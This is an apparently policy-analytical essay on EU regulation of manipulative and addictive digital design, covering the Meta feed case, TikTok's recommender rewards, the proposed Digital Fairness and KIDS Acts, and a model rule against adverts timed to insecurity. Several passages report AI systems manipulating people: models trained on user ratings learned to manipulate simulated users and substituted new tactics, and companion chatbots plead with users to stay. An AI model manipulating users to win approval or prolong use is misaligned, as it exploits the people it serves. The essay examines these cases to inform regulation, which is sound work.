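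Meta had offered the alternative feed, but the interface undid the user's choice whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. The problem was therefore the interface's design, not a missing disclosure or option. The court found breaches of the DSA's articles on recommender systems, reasoning that having to choose again and again "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users' autonomy". According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the judges also considered this contrary to Article 25. Making users choose again resembles the repeated requests that Article 25 gives as an example.

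The court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of feed and make the option easy to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta changed the apps for most Dutch users on 6 January 2026. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty, partly because Meta would have reached the old maximum after only 50 days. The appeal judges rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that a small downward arrow was too obscure a way to reach the other feed, because they thought people generally recognise it as the sign for a menu.

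The appeal ruling is a weaker precedent than it looks. Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the DSA, so the judges did not re-examine it. Meta told Reuters it was confident of its compliance and would fight the case in full proceedings. It has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews how the lower courts applied the law but does not re-examine the facts. The Dutch government pointed out in a reply to parliament, published in the Officiële bekendmakingen, that the Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the DSA.

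Checking compliance took months of repeated tests, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). At least 4% of users still had the old interface two months after many others had received the new one. Meta also regularly shows different versions to different groups to find out which works best, so the testers could not tell whether an unexpected screen was an experiment, a bug or a breach. By August 2026 they had concluded that Meta seemed to comply. Cohen's worry about tailored stimuli therefore applies to enforcement too, even when the order concerns something as visible as a menu.

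Fabbri asks whether people will use the control they have gained. The ruling changes how content is selected only for those who switch, and everyone else keeps the feed Meta prefers.

### Changing what the feed is rewarded for

The Commission's proposals for TikTok would affect even people who never open a settings menu. Viewing time was the reward in the loop that produced the dieting videos. If TikTok stopped using it as a reward, watching such videos for ten minutes while sad would no longer lead the system to show more of them.

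But explicit preferences also have problems. Thumbs-up ratings are a very explicit form of feedback, and Williams and colleagues' models learned to manipulate the simulated users who gave them. A feed is less dangerous in this respect because it ranks existing videos and cannot persuade users to approve of them, although the people who make the videos can try. A more ordinary problem is that the 19-year-old may follow dieting accounts on purpose, so a system that ranks by her stated preferences would keep showing her the videos that make her feel worse.

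A limit on repetition would deal with that case better than a new reward. For Isola, an effective measure reduces how often, and for how long, people receive runs of recommendations that harm through repetition. One could test this by taking users who have just watched several dieting videos and counting how many of their next 50 videos are about dieting, with and without the safeguard. If the number fell from 12 to 11, the safeguard would do very little. The law doesn't set an acceptable number, so the company proposes one and the Commission can dispute it.

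Articles 34 and 35 would not apply to the same feed on a smaller network. Article 28 would still protect a 17-year-old user, but the 19-year-old would need a consumer authority willing to treat another hour of scrolling as a transactional decision.

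## What would the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act add?

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would answer the question about scrolling. Article 3(3) makes clear that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). The Commission had already proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*).

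Neither proposal is law. Parliament and Council must agree on each text and can change any part of it. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that before these proposals, the term "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative provisions (the articles that create rights and duties) of an EU legislative text.

### A new form for consumer law

The Digital Fairness Act would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, keep its substance and add a chapter with nearly twenty new duties for digital commerce. Sibony and colleagues call the title a misnomer because the law would also cover physical shops.

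Each member state has to write a directive into its national law, whereas a regulation applies directly. As a regulation, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace 27 national versions with one text. It would also let the Commission enforce consumer law itself in some cases, which is possible only if the rules apply directly. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this enforcement power is the more important reason for switching from a directive to a regulation.

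The Commission could investigate infringements that are widespread across the EU and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, the same maximum as under the DSA. These powers depend on a separate reform of enforcement, as Benton (2026) reports in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*. When national authorities impose the fines in cross-border cases, the maximum would be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

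Breaching any of the new digital duties would automatically count as an unfair practice, so an authority that found a breach would not also have to prove that the practice changes the average consumer's decisions. The authority would still need the general rules for anything the new duties don't cover. Under those rules, the clarification about continued use would settle the first step of the argument that Esposito made with Ferreira in 2024, but the authority would still have to show that an endless feed keeps people using the service for longer and that the method is unfair.

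### Tricks that no trader could use

Article 10 would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces "in a manner that is likely ..." or to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. The ban would apply to the airline's seat page whether or not the airline used AI to build it. Because the test is an interface's likely effect, an authority would not have to prove what its designers intended.

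The scope of the ban's first half depends on how courts interpret "manipulate". If they adopted Susser and colleagues' definition, an interface that openly pressured people would not be manipulative. The second half could still apply if the pressure changed what people bought or, given Article 3(3), how long they stayed.

An annex would prohibit ten designs in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. False claims that a product is almost sold out would also be illegal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), accepts that existing law often prohibits such tricks.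 But regulators have needed complex legal assessments to establish that the tricks are unfair, and their use has spread.

A fixed list can miss new manipulative tactics. When Williams and colleagues removed one such tactic from a model's training data, the model learned another. The Commission could add designs to the list through delegated acts, which it adopts itself under powers granted by Parliament and Council. EU treaty law doesn't allow delegated acts to change the essential elements of a law, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether new outright bans are essential. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

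Article 29 would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital chapter, including through interface design. A company required to offer a setting probably could not reset the user's choice each time the app reopened, as Meta did with its feeds.

The proposal would also narrow the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces. Article 25 of the DSA does not apply to practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and the proposal would replace references to that Directive with references to the new regulation. Once staying on a service counts as a transactional decision, a platform could argue that most designs that keep people scrolling fall under consumer law. This would matter less if the Commission gained its new powers over consumer cases, and it would not affect very large platforms' duty to manage systemic risks. Still, Domínguez de Olazábal is right that the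 relationship between the two bans needs clarifying.

### An off switch for adults

The proposal is more cautious about addictive design. Article 17 recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward people for returning daily, and certain AI interactions can encourage compulsive or excessive use. But for adults it would largely leave these features legal and switched on, and require companies to let people turn them off.

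*欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese press report on the draft, also mentions notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. It describes the AI systems concerned as simulating personal relationships to encourage people to keep interacting.

According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission's impact assessment considered a stricter rule that would turn such features off by default for everyone. The Commission rejected it partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to these features. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, so it is weak evidence of what the public as a whole wants.

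The Commission's concern about business models suggests that it expected the default to matter a great deal, and research on defaults supports that expectation. When autoplay is on by default, many people who would never have chosen it will probably leave it on.

One advantage of a switch over a label is that the user can set it in advance. A label on the timed advert has to work late in the evening, when the 19-year-old feels worst, but she could turn off autoplay on a Sunday morning and it would stay off every night. She would still have to foresee the problem and find the setting, so Cohen's objection to leaving people to protect themselves applies here too, though with less force.

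Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of what happened with cookie banners. In her account, companies made consent hard to navigate, and the frustration this caused became an argument for weakening privacy law. The blacklist and Article 29 would give authorities ways to act against deliberate obstruction. Authorities would still have to detect it, and Bits of Freedom's testers needed months to check whether Meta had fixed one menu.

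She also asks whether a feature with an off switch could still be illegal as a manipulative interface or an unfair practice. Parliament and Council should answer that explicitly, because the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act already treat labels as a mitigating measure, and platforms would surely argue that an off switch should count at least as much.

Even if everyone used the switch, much of the feed would stay the same. Without autoplay or endless scrolling, the 19-year-old would reach a stopping point sooner, but the next page could still contain mostly dieting videos. Autoplay, scrolling and streaks affect how a service delivers videos, while the Commission's November case against TikTok concerns which videos the platform selects.

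Article 17 would be a considerable change for the companion chatbot because it would give users a right to turn off relationship simulation that prolongs use. Unlike the AI Act's ban, this right would not depend on evidence of significant harm. Its effect would depend largely on what the setting turned off. People who had grown fond of their companion would not use a setting that removed its whole personality. They could keep the companion and still end a conversation without pressure if the setting removed only its attempts to keep them talking after a goodbye.

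The blacklist might also help here. Someone who says goodbye has decided to leave, and replying with a plea to stay is an attempt to reverse that decision. It is doubtful whether a single plea counts as a "repeated attempt", but in many of the conversations that De Freitas and colleagues studied, people had to say more than once that they were leaving.

### Stricter rules for minors

The KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") covers social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, AI companions, general chatbots and app stores, according to Galissaire's *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?* (2026). Much of it would make the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors binding.

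Article 9 would bar social media and video-sharing platforms from any design or way of operating that is "intended or likely" to make minors use them compulsively or excessively. The designs it names include:

- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications designed to pull minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- mechanisms that press users to return regularly or lose benefits.

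The words "or likely" matter for stimuli that a system learns by trial and error. If the system found that bedtime notifications brought teenagers back, the platform could not defend itself by showing that nobody had planned this. An authority would still have to decide how much use is excessive, which is harder than checking whether a video starts by itself.

Galissaire describes Article 9 as a rule for social media and video-sharing platforms, so an AI companion's plea to a 13-year-old would have to fall under the same chapter's duties for AI companions. AI Act supervisors would enforce those duties, while DSA enforcers would handle social media, video-sharing and gaming platforms and app stores.

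The proposal would also limit who can have an account on social media and video-sharing platforms. Children under 13 generally could not create one. Those aged 13 and 14 could have a "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, with restrictions on features, contacts and screen time. From 15, teenagers could open their own accounts, and the design rules would protect them until they turned 18.

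Together, the two proposals would treat the same feature very differently depending on the user's age.

| Feature | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Fake notifications and other blacklisted tricks | Banned | Banned |
| Autoplay and endless feeds | Banned on social media and video platforms if there are no meaningful breaks | Off switch |
| Streaks that press users to return | Banned on social media and video platforms | Off switch |
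| AI that simulates a relationship to prolong use | Duties for AI companions and chatbots | Off switch |
| Paid virtual currencies in games | Off by default until a parent approves | Price in real money |
| Loot boxes, which players buy without knowing what they contain | Banned | No equivalent ban |

The table combines both proposals. The rules on virtual currencies and the ban on loot boxes come from the Digital Fairness Act; Stanciuc (2026) reports the ban in *Digital Fairness Act*. Of these features, only virtual currencies would be off by default, and only for minors.

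The 19-year-old might benefit from the rules for minors anyway. A service would have to apply the KIDS Act's design duties unless an age check had shown that the user was over 18, so the network would have to give her the version with meaningful breaks until she proved her age. Under the DSA's ban on profiled adverts to minors, by contrast, a platform that doesn't know a user's age can treat that user as an adult. The KIDS Act would also give platforms a strong reason to persuade adults to complete the check, because they could then give those adults a more addictive feed.

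### Who counts as vulnerable

Article 5(3) of the Digital Fairness Act would extend consumer law's exception for vulnerable groups to people affected by any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues see this as recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a particular group.

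That improves on the AI Act's closed list. Grief after a partner's death is neither a disability nor a social or economic situation, but it could be grave enough to impair judgement. An authority could then assess an advert for an expensive funeral from the perspective of the bereaved.

The word "gravity" is the difficulty. Domínguez de Olazábal discusses the change under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough", and argues that exhaustion, loneliness, money worries or distress can alter how someone responds to commercial pressure. These conditions can be ordinary or disastrous. A platform can profit from the ordinary ones by timing adverts to moments of insecurity, but one bad evening would probably not meet the test.

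Other proposals avoided this threshold. In a checklist, the European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wanted the definition of the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. It also wanted "fairness by design and by default" to become part of the professional diligence that the law expects of businesses. A DSA Observatory policy brief (2026) suggested stating in the general clause that exploiting digital vulnerability breaches professional diligence.

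The brief's suggestion fits the timed advert best because it starts from what the company does. An authority would ask whether the platform had exploited a weakness, without first having to decide whether that weakness was serious enough to put the 19-year-old in a protected class.

### The advert that Article 12 leaves out

Article 12 deals with personalised adverts, so a rule against adverts timed to insecurity would naturally belong there. Its two bans would stop traders from using profiling to target an advert at someone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor, and from using profiling based on sensitive data, such as health data.

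The DSA already contains both bans. Article 12 would extend them to traders that aren't online platforms, such as a fitness app that shows adverts, but it exempts platforms that the DSA's bans already cover. Nothing would change for the supplement advert on the social network, whether the user is 17 or 19.

The Commission had reason to go further. In 2024 its president instructed the new consumer commissioner to tackle online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes", and the proposal's explanatory memorandum cites this mandate. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain one.

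If that account is right, the Commission's own analysis favoured banning the stimulus that most worried Cohen, but the Commission left the ban out of its proposal. For the present question, this is the proposal's largest gap, because no other rule in the package is aimed so directly at adverts that target adults at weak moments.

The omission looks odd beside Article 13, which concerns personalised prices. A trader that is reasonably certain a consumer is a minor *or vulnerable* could not use profiling to set that person a price reasonably likely to cause harm. Suppose a seller learned that a customer had just lost her job and was too distressed to compare offers. Charging her more for that reason could be illegal under Article 13, but using the same knowledge to time an advert would not be illegal under Article 12, although it might cost her just as much.

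Privacy is one possible reason for caution, but it is a poor reason for leaving out a ban on adverts timed to insecurity. A ban that depends on knowing who is vulnerable could encourage companies to collect more data to find out, and under Articles 12 and 13, traders don't have to process additional personal data to establish whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. However, a platform that times adverts to insecurity has already inferred the weakness, so the ban would only stop it from using that inference.

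An authority would therefore have to rely on more general rules. It could argue under Article 10 that choosing the moment for an advert is part of operating an interface, and that doing so covertly to exploit insecurity is likely to manipulate consumers. It could also use the rules on aggressive practices that the proposal carries over from the old Directive. Either argument might succeed, but the company could point out in court that the legislature had considered a specific ban and decided against it.

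### Influencers and cigarettes

Article 11 would do more to address Cohen's other leading example. Influencers would have to disclose their commercial intent in every communication, using the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". The companies that pay them would have to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that they comply. This addresses the DSA's reliance on influencers to declare commercial posts themselves.

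Article 11 would also ban influencer marketing of products that traders may not lawfully advertise. Where tobacco advertising is illegal, an influencer paid to pose with a cigarette would break the law even if the post were clearly labelled as advertising. The article therefore combines a transparency duty for ordinary products with a prohibition for products whose advertising is already banned as too harmful.

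### Costs, benefits and the objection from industry

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. According to the Chinese press report, the assessment also estimates that consumers would avoid €88.4 billion in financial losses between 2025 and 2035, and that businesses would spend €678 million a year on compliance. Spread evenly over the decade, the avoided financial losses are roughly €8–9 billion a year, so about €5 billion of the yearly benefit would be the value of time saved.

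These totals cover the whole package, including subscriptions and misleading prices, so they do not show how much an off switch for autoplay would achieve. For a company that earns its revenue from users' attention, the main cost is lost advertising rather than compliance, because the platform shows no adverts during the time users spend away from it.

Industry groups objected before seeing the proposal. In a joint letter, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) and other signatories warned against prescriptive design requirements, a longer blacklist and DSA-style duties for every online business, which they said would duplicate existing rules. They added that the Commission's main evidence, a 2024 review of consumer law, predated the full application of the DSA and the AI Act.

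The objection has some force for very large platforms. The Commission is already pursuing TikTok and Meta under the DSA over autoplay and infinite scroll, and another law on the same features could produce conflicting decisions. The objection is much weaker for the airline and the companion app, because the DSA's design rules normally don't apply to them.

### What Parliament and Council have said so far

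The European Parliament and the Council both asked for action before the Commission made its proposals, but Parliament asked for more. It called for legislation against addictive design in December 2023. In November 2025 it also asked for a ban on the most harmful addictive practices and for other addictive features to be off by default for minors, according to Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. The Council's conclusions of February 2026 recognised only "the need to address existing regulatory gaps".

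Parliament's request concerned minors, so it doesn't commit members to turning these features off for adults. But members who want to restore the stricter default or the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities could cite the Commission's impact assessment, which considered both.

The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for a law that makes so many businesses redesign their interfaces. The negotiations will probably take longer than that, since the DSA took nearly two years from proposal to adoption and the AI Act about three. At that pace, the off switch would reach users between late 2029 and early 2031, when the 19-year-old will be at least 22.

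## What would a ban on manipulative stimuli have to specify?

A ban on adverts timed to insecurity is easy to demand, but hard to write without also banning apps that help people give up smoking. Cohen ends the 2023 article with an outline of a remedy that tries to separate the two. It has four parts:

- The ban would cover AI that is intended to change someone's behaviour by using weaknesses inferred about that person through profiling.
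- It would not cover ordinary choice architecture, meaning the way a shop or website arranges options, if the arrangement relies only on general knowledge of psychology.
- It would not cover tools that people adopt for goals of their own, such as saving money or drinking less, but users would have to consent expressly to the techniques.
- Companies could use what they learn about these users only for the goal the user chose, "without the usual exceptions".

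The consent requirement is a form of disclosure. In an example Cohen takes from Naomi Jacobs, an app for people who want to drink less asks them separately, before it starts, whether they agree to track their drinking and whether they agree to receive up to five text messages a day. Cohen would make leaving effortless but opting in slightly laborious, so that people stop to think. This disclosure has a better chance of working than a label on a late-night advert, because people read it before the influence begins and while they are looking for help.

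The proposed ban has gaps. Because it uses the word "intended", a company could argue that its system learned to exploit a weakness without anyone planning it. The airline's seat page would remain legal because every visitor sees the same layout. Cohen would also exempt tools that serve a goal the user has chosen, even if that goal is bad for the user, so an app could press someone with an eating disorder to eat less if she had asked it to. Cohen leaves such cases to other laws.

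Consent could become a loophole too. A social network might ask, "Would you like to see offers when you need a boost?" and treat a yes as the user's own goal. To prevent this, the law would have to bar companies from supplying a goal and then claiming that the user chose it.

### What the ban would regulate

Yi and Li identify three obstacles to regulating dark patterns: it is hard to say what is wrong with each one, it is hard to show harm that a court can act on, and the term keeps expanding. Of the 50 law papers they reviewed, 38% mainly assessed whether existing legislation works, while only 14% assessed whether a practice is legitimate. Anyone drafting a ban must first decide which practices are illegitimate, and has less research to draw on for that question.

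A drafter also has to decide which part of the process to regulate.

| Object of the rule | Example | What an inspector would check | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | A companion app may not plead with users who say goodbye | The app's replies | Use a different tactic |
| Selection process | An advertising system may not use signs of distress to choose the moment | Which signals change the system's choices | Use another signal that tends to accompany distress |
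| Reward | Developers may not train a feed to maximise viewing time | The training objective | Reward something that rises with viewing time |
| Data | Companies may not infer users' emotional states | Stored data and inferences | Let the model learn the pattern without naming it |

Compliance is easiest to check with a rule about the stimulus, which also suits the airline page and the chatbot's farewell. Such a rule works badly for adverts because it restricts speech. A ban on emotional appeals would affect charities, novelists, politicians and the warnings on cigarette packets, all of which use guilt and fear. A rule about selection, by contrast, would leave the advertiser free to publish the same picture and words.

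Regulating the reward could prevent many tactics at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet. But the rule would also apply to services whose users are happy, and the replacement reward may cause problems of its own, as user ratings did in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

Rules about data apply at the earliest stage. According to BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, companies trade profiles that use keywords such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior". BEUC wants to prohibit any personalisation that exploits vulnerabilities, and suggests considering a general ban on adverts based on tracking or profiling. The general ban would stop the timed advert without anyone having to define manipulation, but it would also stop a shop from using profiles to show pushchairs to new parents.

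Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2025) go further in one respect. Their background paper for EDRi, *A Rights-Based Digital Fairness Act*, would explicitly ban "profiling-based nudging, and real-time interface adaptation". Read literally, this would prohibit an app that notices a smoker's craving and sends encouragement. To avoid that result, which they presumably do not want, a data rule needs Cohen's exception for self-chosen goals.

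For the timed advert, the best target for a ban is the selection process, because only the timing distinguishes this advert from others for the same supplement. Targeting the process also answers the objection that no design is neutral. The platform would only have to stop basing the timing on signs of insecurity, which it could do by scheduling the advert by the calendar or at random, without having to find a neutral moment.

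### Intended, likely or proven effects

A rule based on intent punishes only those who deserve it and gives developers some assurance that an unforeseen side effect will not make them lawbreakers. But it misses manipulation that a system learns without anyone intending it, and it gives companies a reason not to find out what their systems do.

Proof of an actual effect would be the fairest basis for a penalty, but the authority would have to wait until people had been affected. The best evidence would also come from experiments that only the company can run.

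It is usually impossible to prove that an advert caused one person's purchase, because nobody can observe what the 19-year-old would have done without it. Experiments can only compare groups. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 insecure people buy the supplement after seeing the advert, and 30 in every 1,000 similar people buy it without seeing it. If the advert put nobody off, it caused 20 of the 50 purchases, so there is a 40% chance that it caused any given one. A court that asked whether the advert more likely than not caused her purchase would have to answer no, even though the advert raised sales by two thirds.

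A ban should therefore depend on the likely effect on people in a given state, as the proposed Digital Fairness Act does for manipulative interfaces. Intent could still affect the size of the fine. Buyers would also need a remedy that doesn't require them to prove what caused their own purchase, such as a right to return anything they bought through unlawful targeting.

### Whose weakness counts

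Lists of vulnerable groups are predictable but leave out the 19-year-old. At the other extreme, Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat argue that most digital services put *all* users in a vulnerable position, though not equally. That may be a good reason for general consumer protection, but it would be useless as a condition in a ban, because a condition that everyone always meets cannot distinguish the timed advert from any other.

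Cohen thinks vulnerability can arise between a person and a system. In 2012, a European Parliament committee similarly wanted the law to recognise consumers in "a state of temporary powerlessness" caused by a gap between their condition and their surroundings.

Cohen acknowledges that if each case is judged by the individual's actual condition, a company could become liable because a customer happened to be tired for reasons unrelated to its system. The solution is to hold companies responsible only for the weaknesses that their systems respond to or create. Under such a rule, a company would be liable for showing an advert to a grieving widower if its system selected him because of signs of grief, but not if the advert reached him by chance.

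Some of this is uncontested. *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, also calls for special attention to vulnerable consumers. It will be harder to settle whether the law should count someone as vulnerable because they are having a bad evening.

### How much harm

A harm threshold, like the AI Act's requirement of significant harm, keeps authorities from spending time on trivial cases and protects companies whose designs merely annoy people. But BEUC wants protection from all unfair practices "regardless of the harm they may cause".

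BEUC's position is strongest where small losses add up. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat cite an OECD finding that people in the UK spent over £1.6 billion a year on unwanted subscriptions. Few individual subscribers would have suffered significant harm.

A drafter could keep a harm threshold but apply it to the combined losses of everyone affected. This works for financial losses but less well for harms such as the deception of a voter or an hour of lost sleep. For commercial targeting, it seems better to drop the harm requirement and ask only whether the practice is likely to change people's decisions appreciably. The authority can consider the amount of harm when it sets the fine.

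### A list or a general clause

In its 2024 review of consumer law, the European Commission found gaps and legal uncertainties, but also concluded that the law's broad principles had given businesses the certainty they needed. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, by contrast, think the principles' terms, such as "professional diligence", are so vague that companies have defended manipulative designs as innovation, while authorities have acted late and inconsistently.

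A list is clearer but goes out of date, and a company can change a design slightly so that it no longer fits the description. Delegated acts, which Sibony and colleagues favour, would make updating faster. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat propose three layers instead:

1. A block list names practices that are always illegal.
2. A grey list names practices that the law presumes unfair unless the company shows otherwise.
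3. A general duty of fairness covers everything else.

The grey list would be open, so an authority could use published criteria to apply it to an unlisted practice that resembles a listed one in structure. This would help with systems that replace one manipulative tactic with another, but it would also leave companies unsure which practices the list covers. A sensible limit would be for the authority to order a company to stop an unlisted practice and fine it only if it continues.

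### Who has to prove what

All three groups of campaigners and scholars want to shift some of the burden of proof to companies, because companies hold the evidence. BEUC would shift it once consumers signal possible misconduct. In the DSA Observatory's policy brief, John Albert, Marijn Sax and Natali Helberger would require a company to explain a practice and disclose the relevant evidence once there is an indication that the practice is unfair. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat would shift the burden whenever a practice is on the grey list or involves behavioural profiling, personalisation or opaque optimisation of an interface.

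The broadest version would be demanding because nearly every online shop personalises something, and a small one would struggle to prove that its recommendations exploit nobody. Cohen worries that a badly drafted ban would lead small companies in particular to avoid lawful and useful products because they cannot afford the penalties. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat reply that the duties should be the same for everyone and that regulators should supply templates, model assessments and examples. Templates would reduce the paperwork, but they would not cover the cost of any experiment needed to show that a shop's recommendations exploit nobody.

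The brief's version is more workable because it starts with a sign that something is wrong, such as an advert that appears unusually often after certain videos. There is also a case for requiring more proof for fines than for orders. If a company could not explain the pattern, the authority could order it to change the system, but the authority should have to prove a breach before imposing a fine based on worldwide turnover.

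The most useful evidence would be the company's internal records, especially its experiment logs. It would also help if developers tested a new model before release on simulated users, a few of whom are easy to exploit, and checked whether the model treats those users differently. If it does, that would be a good reason not to release it, though a clean result would not prove the system safe for real people.

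### Other duties on designers

Lawmakers could try to influence design without banning a practice. The least restrictive option is a better label. *Design Transparency Labels* (Graziosi and Passarella) proposes notices that appear while a design is influencing the user and come with a control. In its example, a yellow box appears after a YouTube video ends, with a notice that autoplay is on. Tapping the box shows how many videos have played in a row and a switch to turn autoplay off.

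A similar label on the supplement advert could say that the platform had used signs of insecurity, and include a button to stop it from doing so again. This would be more useful than the candid label alone, because one tap would change later adverts. But Graziosi and Passarella have not tested their labels in an experiment. They also suggest adapting the labels to users' past behaviour and the time of day, perhaps turning them from blue to red as a session goes on. This would make the labels tailored stimuli too.

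They hope that companies will adopt such labels to earn trust. That may not be enough, since Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat argue that a few fair companies may achieve little if their rivals keep hiding important terms. A legal duty would at least apply to those rivals too.

**Safe defaults** would protect people who never open a settings menu. BEUC wants apps and websites not to personalise content unless the user asks for it, and addictive features to be off by default. If users also had to opt in before the social network could use their profiles for adverts, most would probably never see the timed advert. The main drawback is that people would lose recommendations they like until they changed the setting. Companies would also press them to change it, so the default would need a rule against manipulative requests for consent.

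**Fairness by design** asks companies to prevent problems while they are building a service. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat propose specific requirements. Users should be able to say what they came for without being diverted from it, pause without losing progress, and reach natural stopping points. Companies should not bundle unrelated consents into setting up a device or an account. These requirements would change endless feeds a lot, but would have little effect on an advert that takes five seconds to read.

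Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat also propose **behavioural design impact assessments**. Before releasing a system that the law presumes unfair, a company would have to document:

- what the system is for and how the company expects it to affect behaviour
- which groups it may affect most
- what the company's own experiments found
- which safeguards it has adopted.

Regulators would receive the document. Auditors would examine whole sequences of screens, because a design can wear people down over several steps that each look harmless. Outside groups would take part early in the design.

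According to the DSA Observatory's brief, however, platforms have gone through three rounds of risk assessments under the DSA and largely avoided discussing the risks of engagement-based feeds and interfaces. They tended to write instead about "bad actors" who post harmful material. A new assessment might also leave out the risks of feeds and interfaces if companies choose the questions. The law could require them to answer a specific question, such as how often the system shows weight-loss adverts to people who have just watched several dieting videos.

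The brief proposes a **duty not to exploit digital asymmetry**, the imbalance of knowledge and power between a company and its users. Albert, Sax and Helberger argue that rules about single decisions miss designs that gradually change people's habits and goals. This describes the feed well, since no single swipe matters much. However, the imbalance exists in almost every dealing with a platform, so the duty's scope depends on what counts as exploiting it. Their proposed ban on "hostile" design, which puts the provider's commercial interests above users' autonomy, has the same problem, since a court could apply it to almost any service funded by advertising.

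These duties can make manipulation less common or easier to detect, but the platform would know more clearly what it must do about the supplement advert under a specific ban.

### A model rule for the timed advert

A short rule might read as follows:

1. No company may operate a system that decides whether, when or in what form a person sees a commercial message on the basis of signs that the person is temporarily less able to judge an offer, for example because of distress, shame or exhaustion.
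2. This applies whether or not anyone chose those signs, whatever the company discloses, and without proof of harm.
3. It does not apply if the message serves a goal that the person chose without prompting from the company, the person has expressly agreed to the technique, and the company uses the data for nothing else.
4. If there is evidence that people see a message more often when they are in such a state, the company must show that the pattern has another cause or change the system.
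5. The company must keep records of delivery times, the signals used, the system's reward and its experiments, and give them to the authority on request.

The rule regulates selection and covers individual, temporary weaknesses. It leaves out the likely-effect test because using a person's weakness to select an advert is objectionable enough to prohibit without proof of a likely effect, and because platforms rarely keep a signal that does not improve results. It covers only commercial messages, so a charity could still promote a helpline to people who seem desperate, and a political party could still time a frightening message. A ban on that political practice would need separate treatment because it would interfere more seriously with political speech.

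**The stop-smoking app** predicts when a user will crave a cigarette and sends a message at that moment. Paragraph 1 may well apply if the app also sells a subscription, because the app times its messages to a temporary weakness. Paragraph 3 exempts it as long as the user wanted to stop smoking and agreed to these messages. The app loses the exemption if it starts using the same predictions to sell a sponsor's nicotine gum, because the user agreed to get help with stopping, not to receive advertising timed to their cravings.

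**A seasonal advert** for a gym appears every January and tells everyone to make up for Christmas. It plays on guilt, and some people who see it will feel bad about their bodies. But the gym timed it by the calendar and used no signs of anyone's state, so the advert is lawful under this rule. Everyone can see it and guess why it appears in January, so it is open to the public scrutiny that Cohen considers a safeguard.

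The case changes if the gym buys space on a social network and the network's system learns to show the advert mostly to people who feel ashamed. The gym may not know this is happening, so Paragraph 1 binds the company that operates the system. The gym could still be liable under general consumer law if it asked for that audience.

Search adverts are a harder case. Someone who types "how to lose weight fast" at midnight has asked for information, and most people would want a search engine to respond, but the same words may be a sign of distress. A drafter could exempt adverts that answer a search, but this would expose some of the people the rule is meant to protect.

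The supplement advert shows how paragraph 4 would work. A platform could say that it shows the advert to people interested in dieting and knows nothing about their insecurities. An authority or a researcher could then recruit volunteers who record how they feel during the day and share the adverts they see.

Suppose the volunteers have 10,000 sessions on the network, 1,000 of them late in the evening after dieting videos. The advert appears at the same rates as in the earlier invented delivery records, 6% of the late sessions and 2% of the others. The volunteers feel bad about their bodies in half of the late sessions and in a tenth of the others. If the advert's frequency depends only on the type of session, the figures are:

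| How the volunteer feels | Sessions | Sessions with the advert | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad about their body | 500 + 900 = 1,400 | 30 + 18 = 48 | 3.4% |
| Otherwise | 500 + 8,100 = 8,600 | 30 + 162 = 192 | 2.2% |

The advert is three times as likely in the late sessions, where insecurity is most common, but only about one and a half times as likely when people feel bad, because the platform's signal is an imperfect guide to mood. A rule that required the advert to appear twice as often when they feel bad would miss this case, so paragraph 4 sets no fixed ratio. The authority would still need enough sessions to rule out chance.

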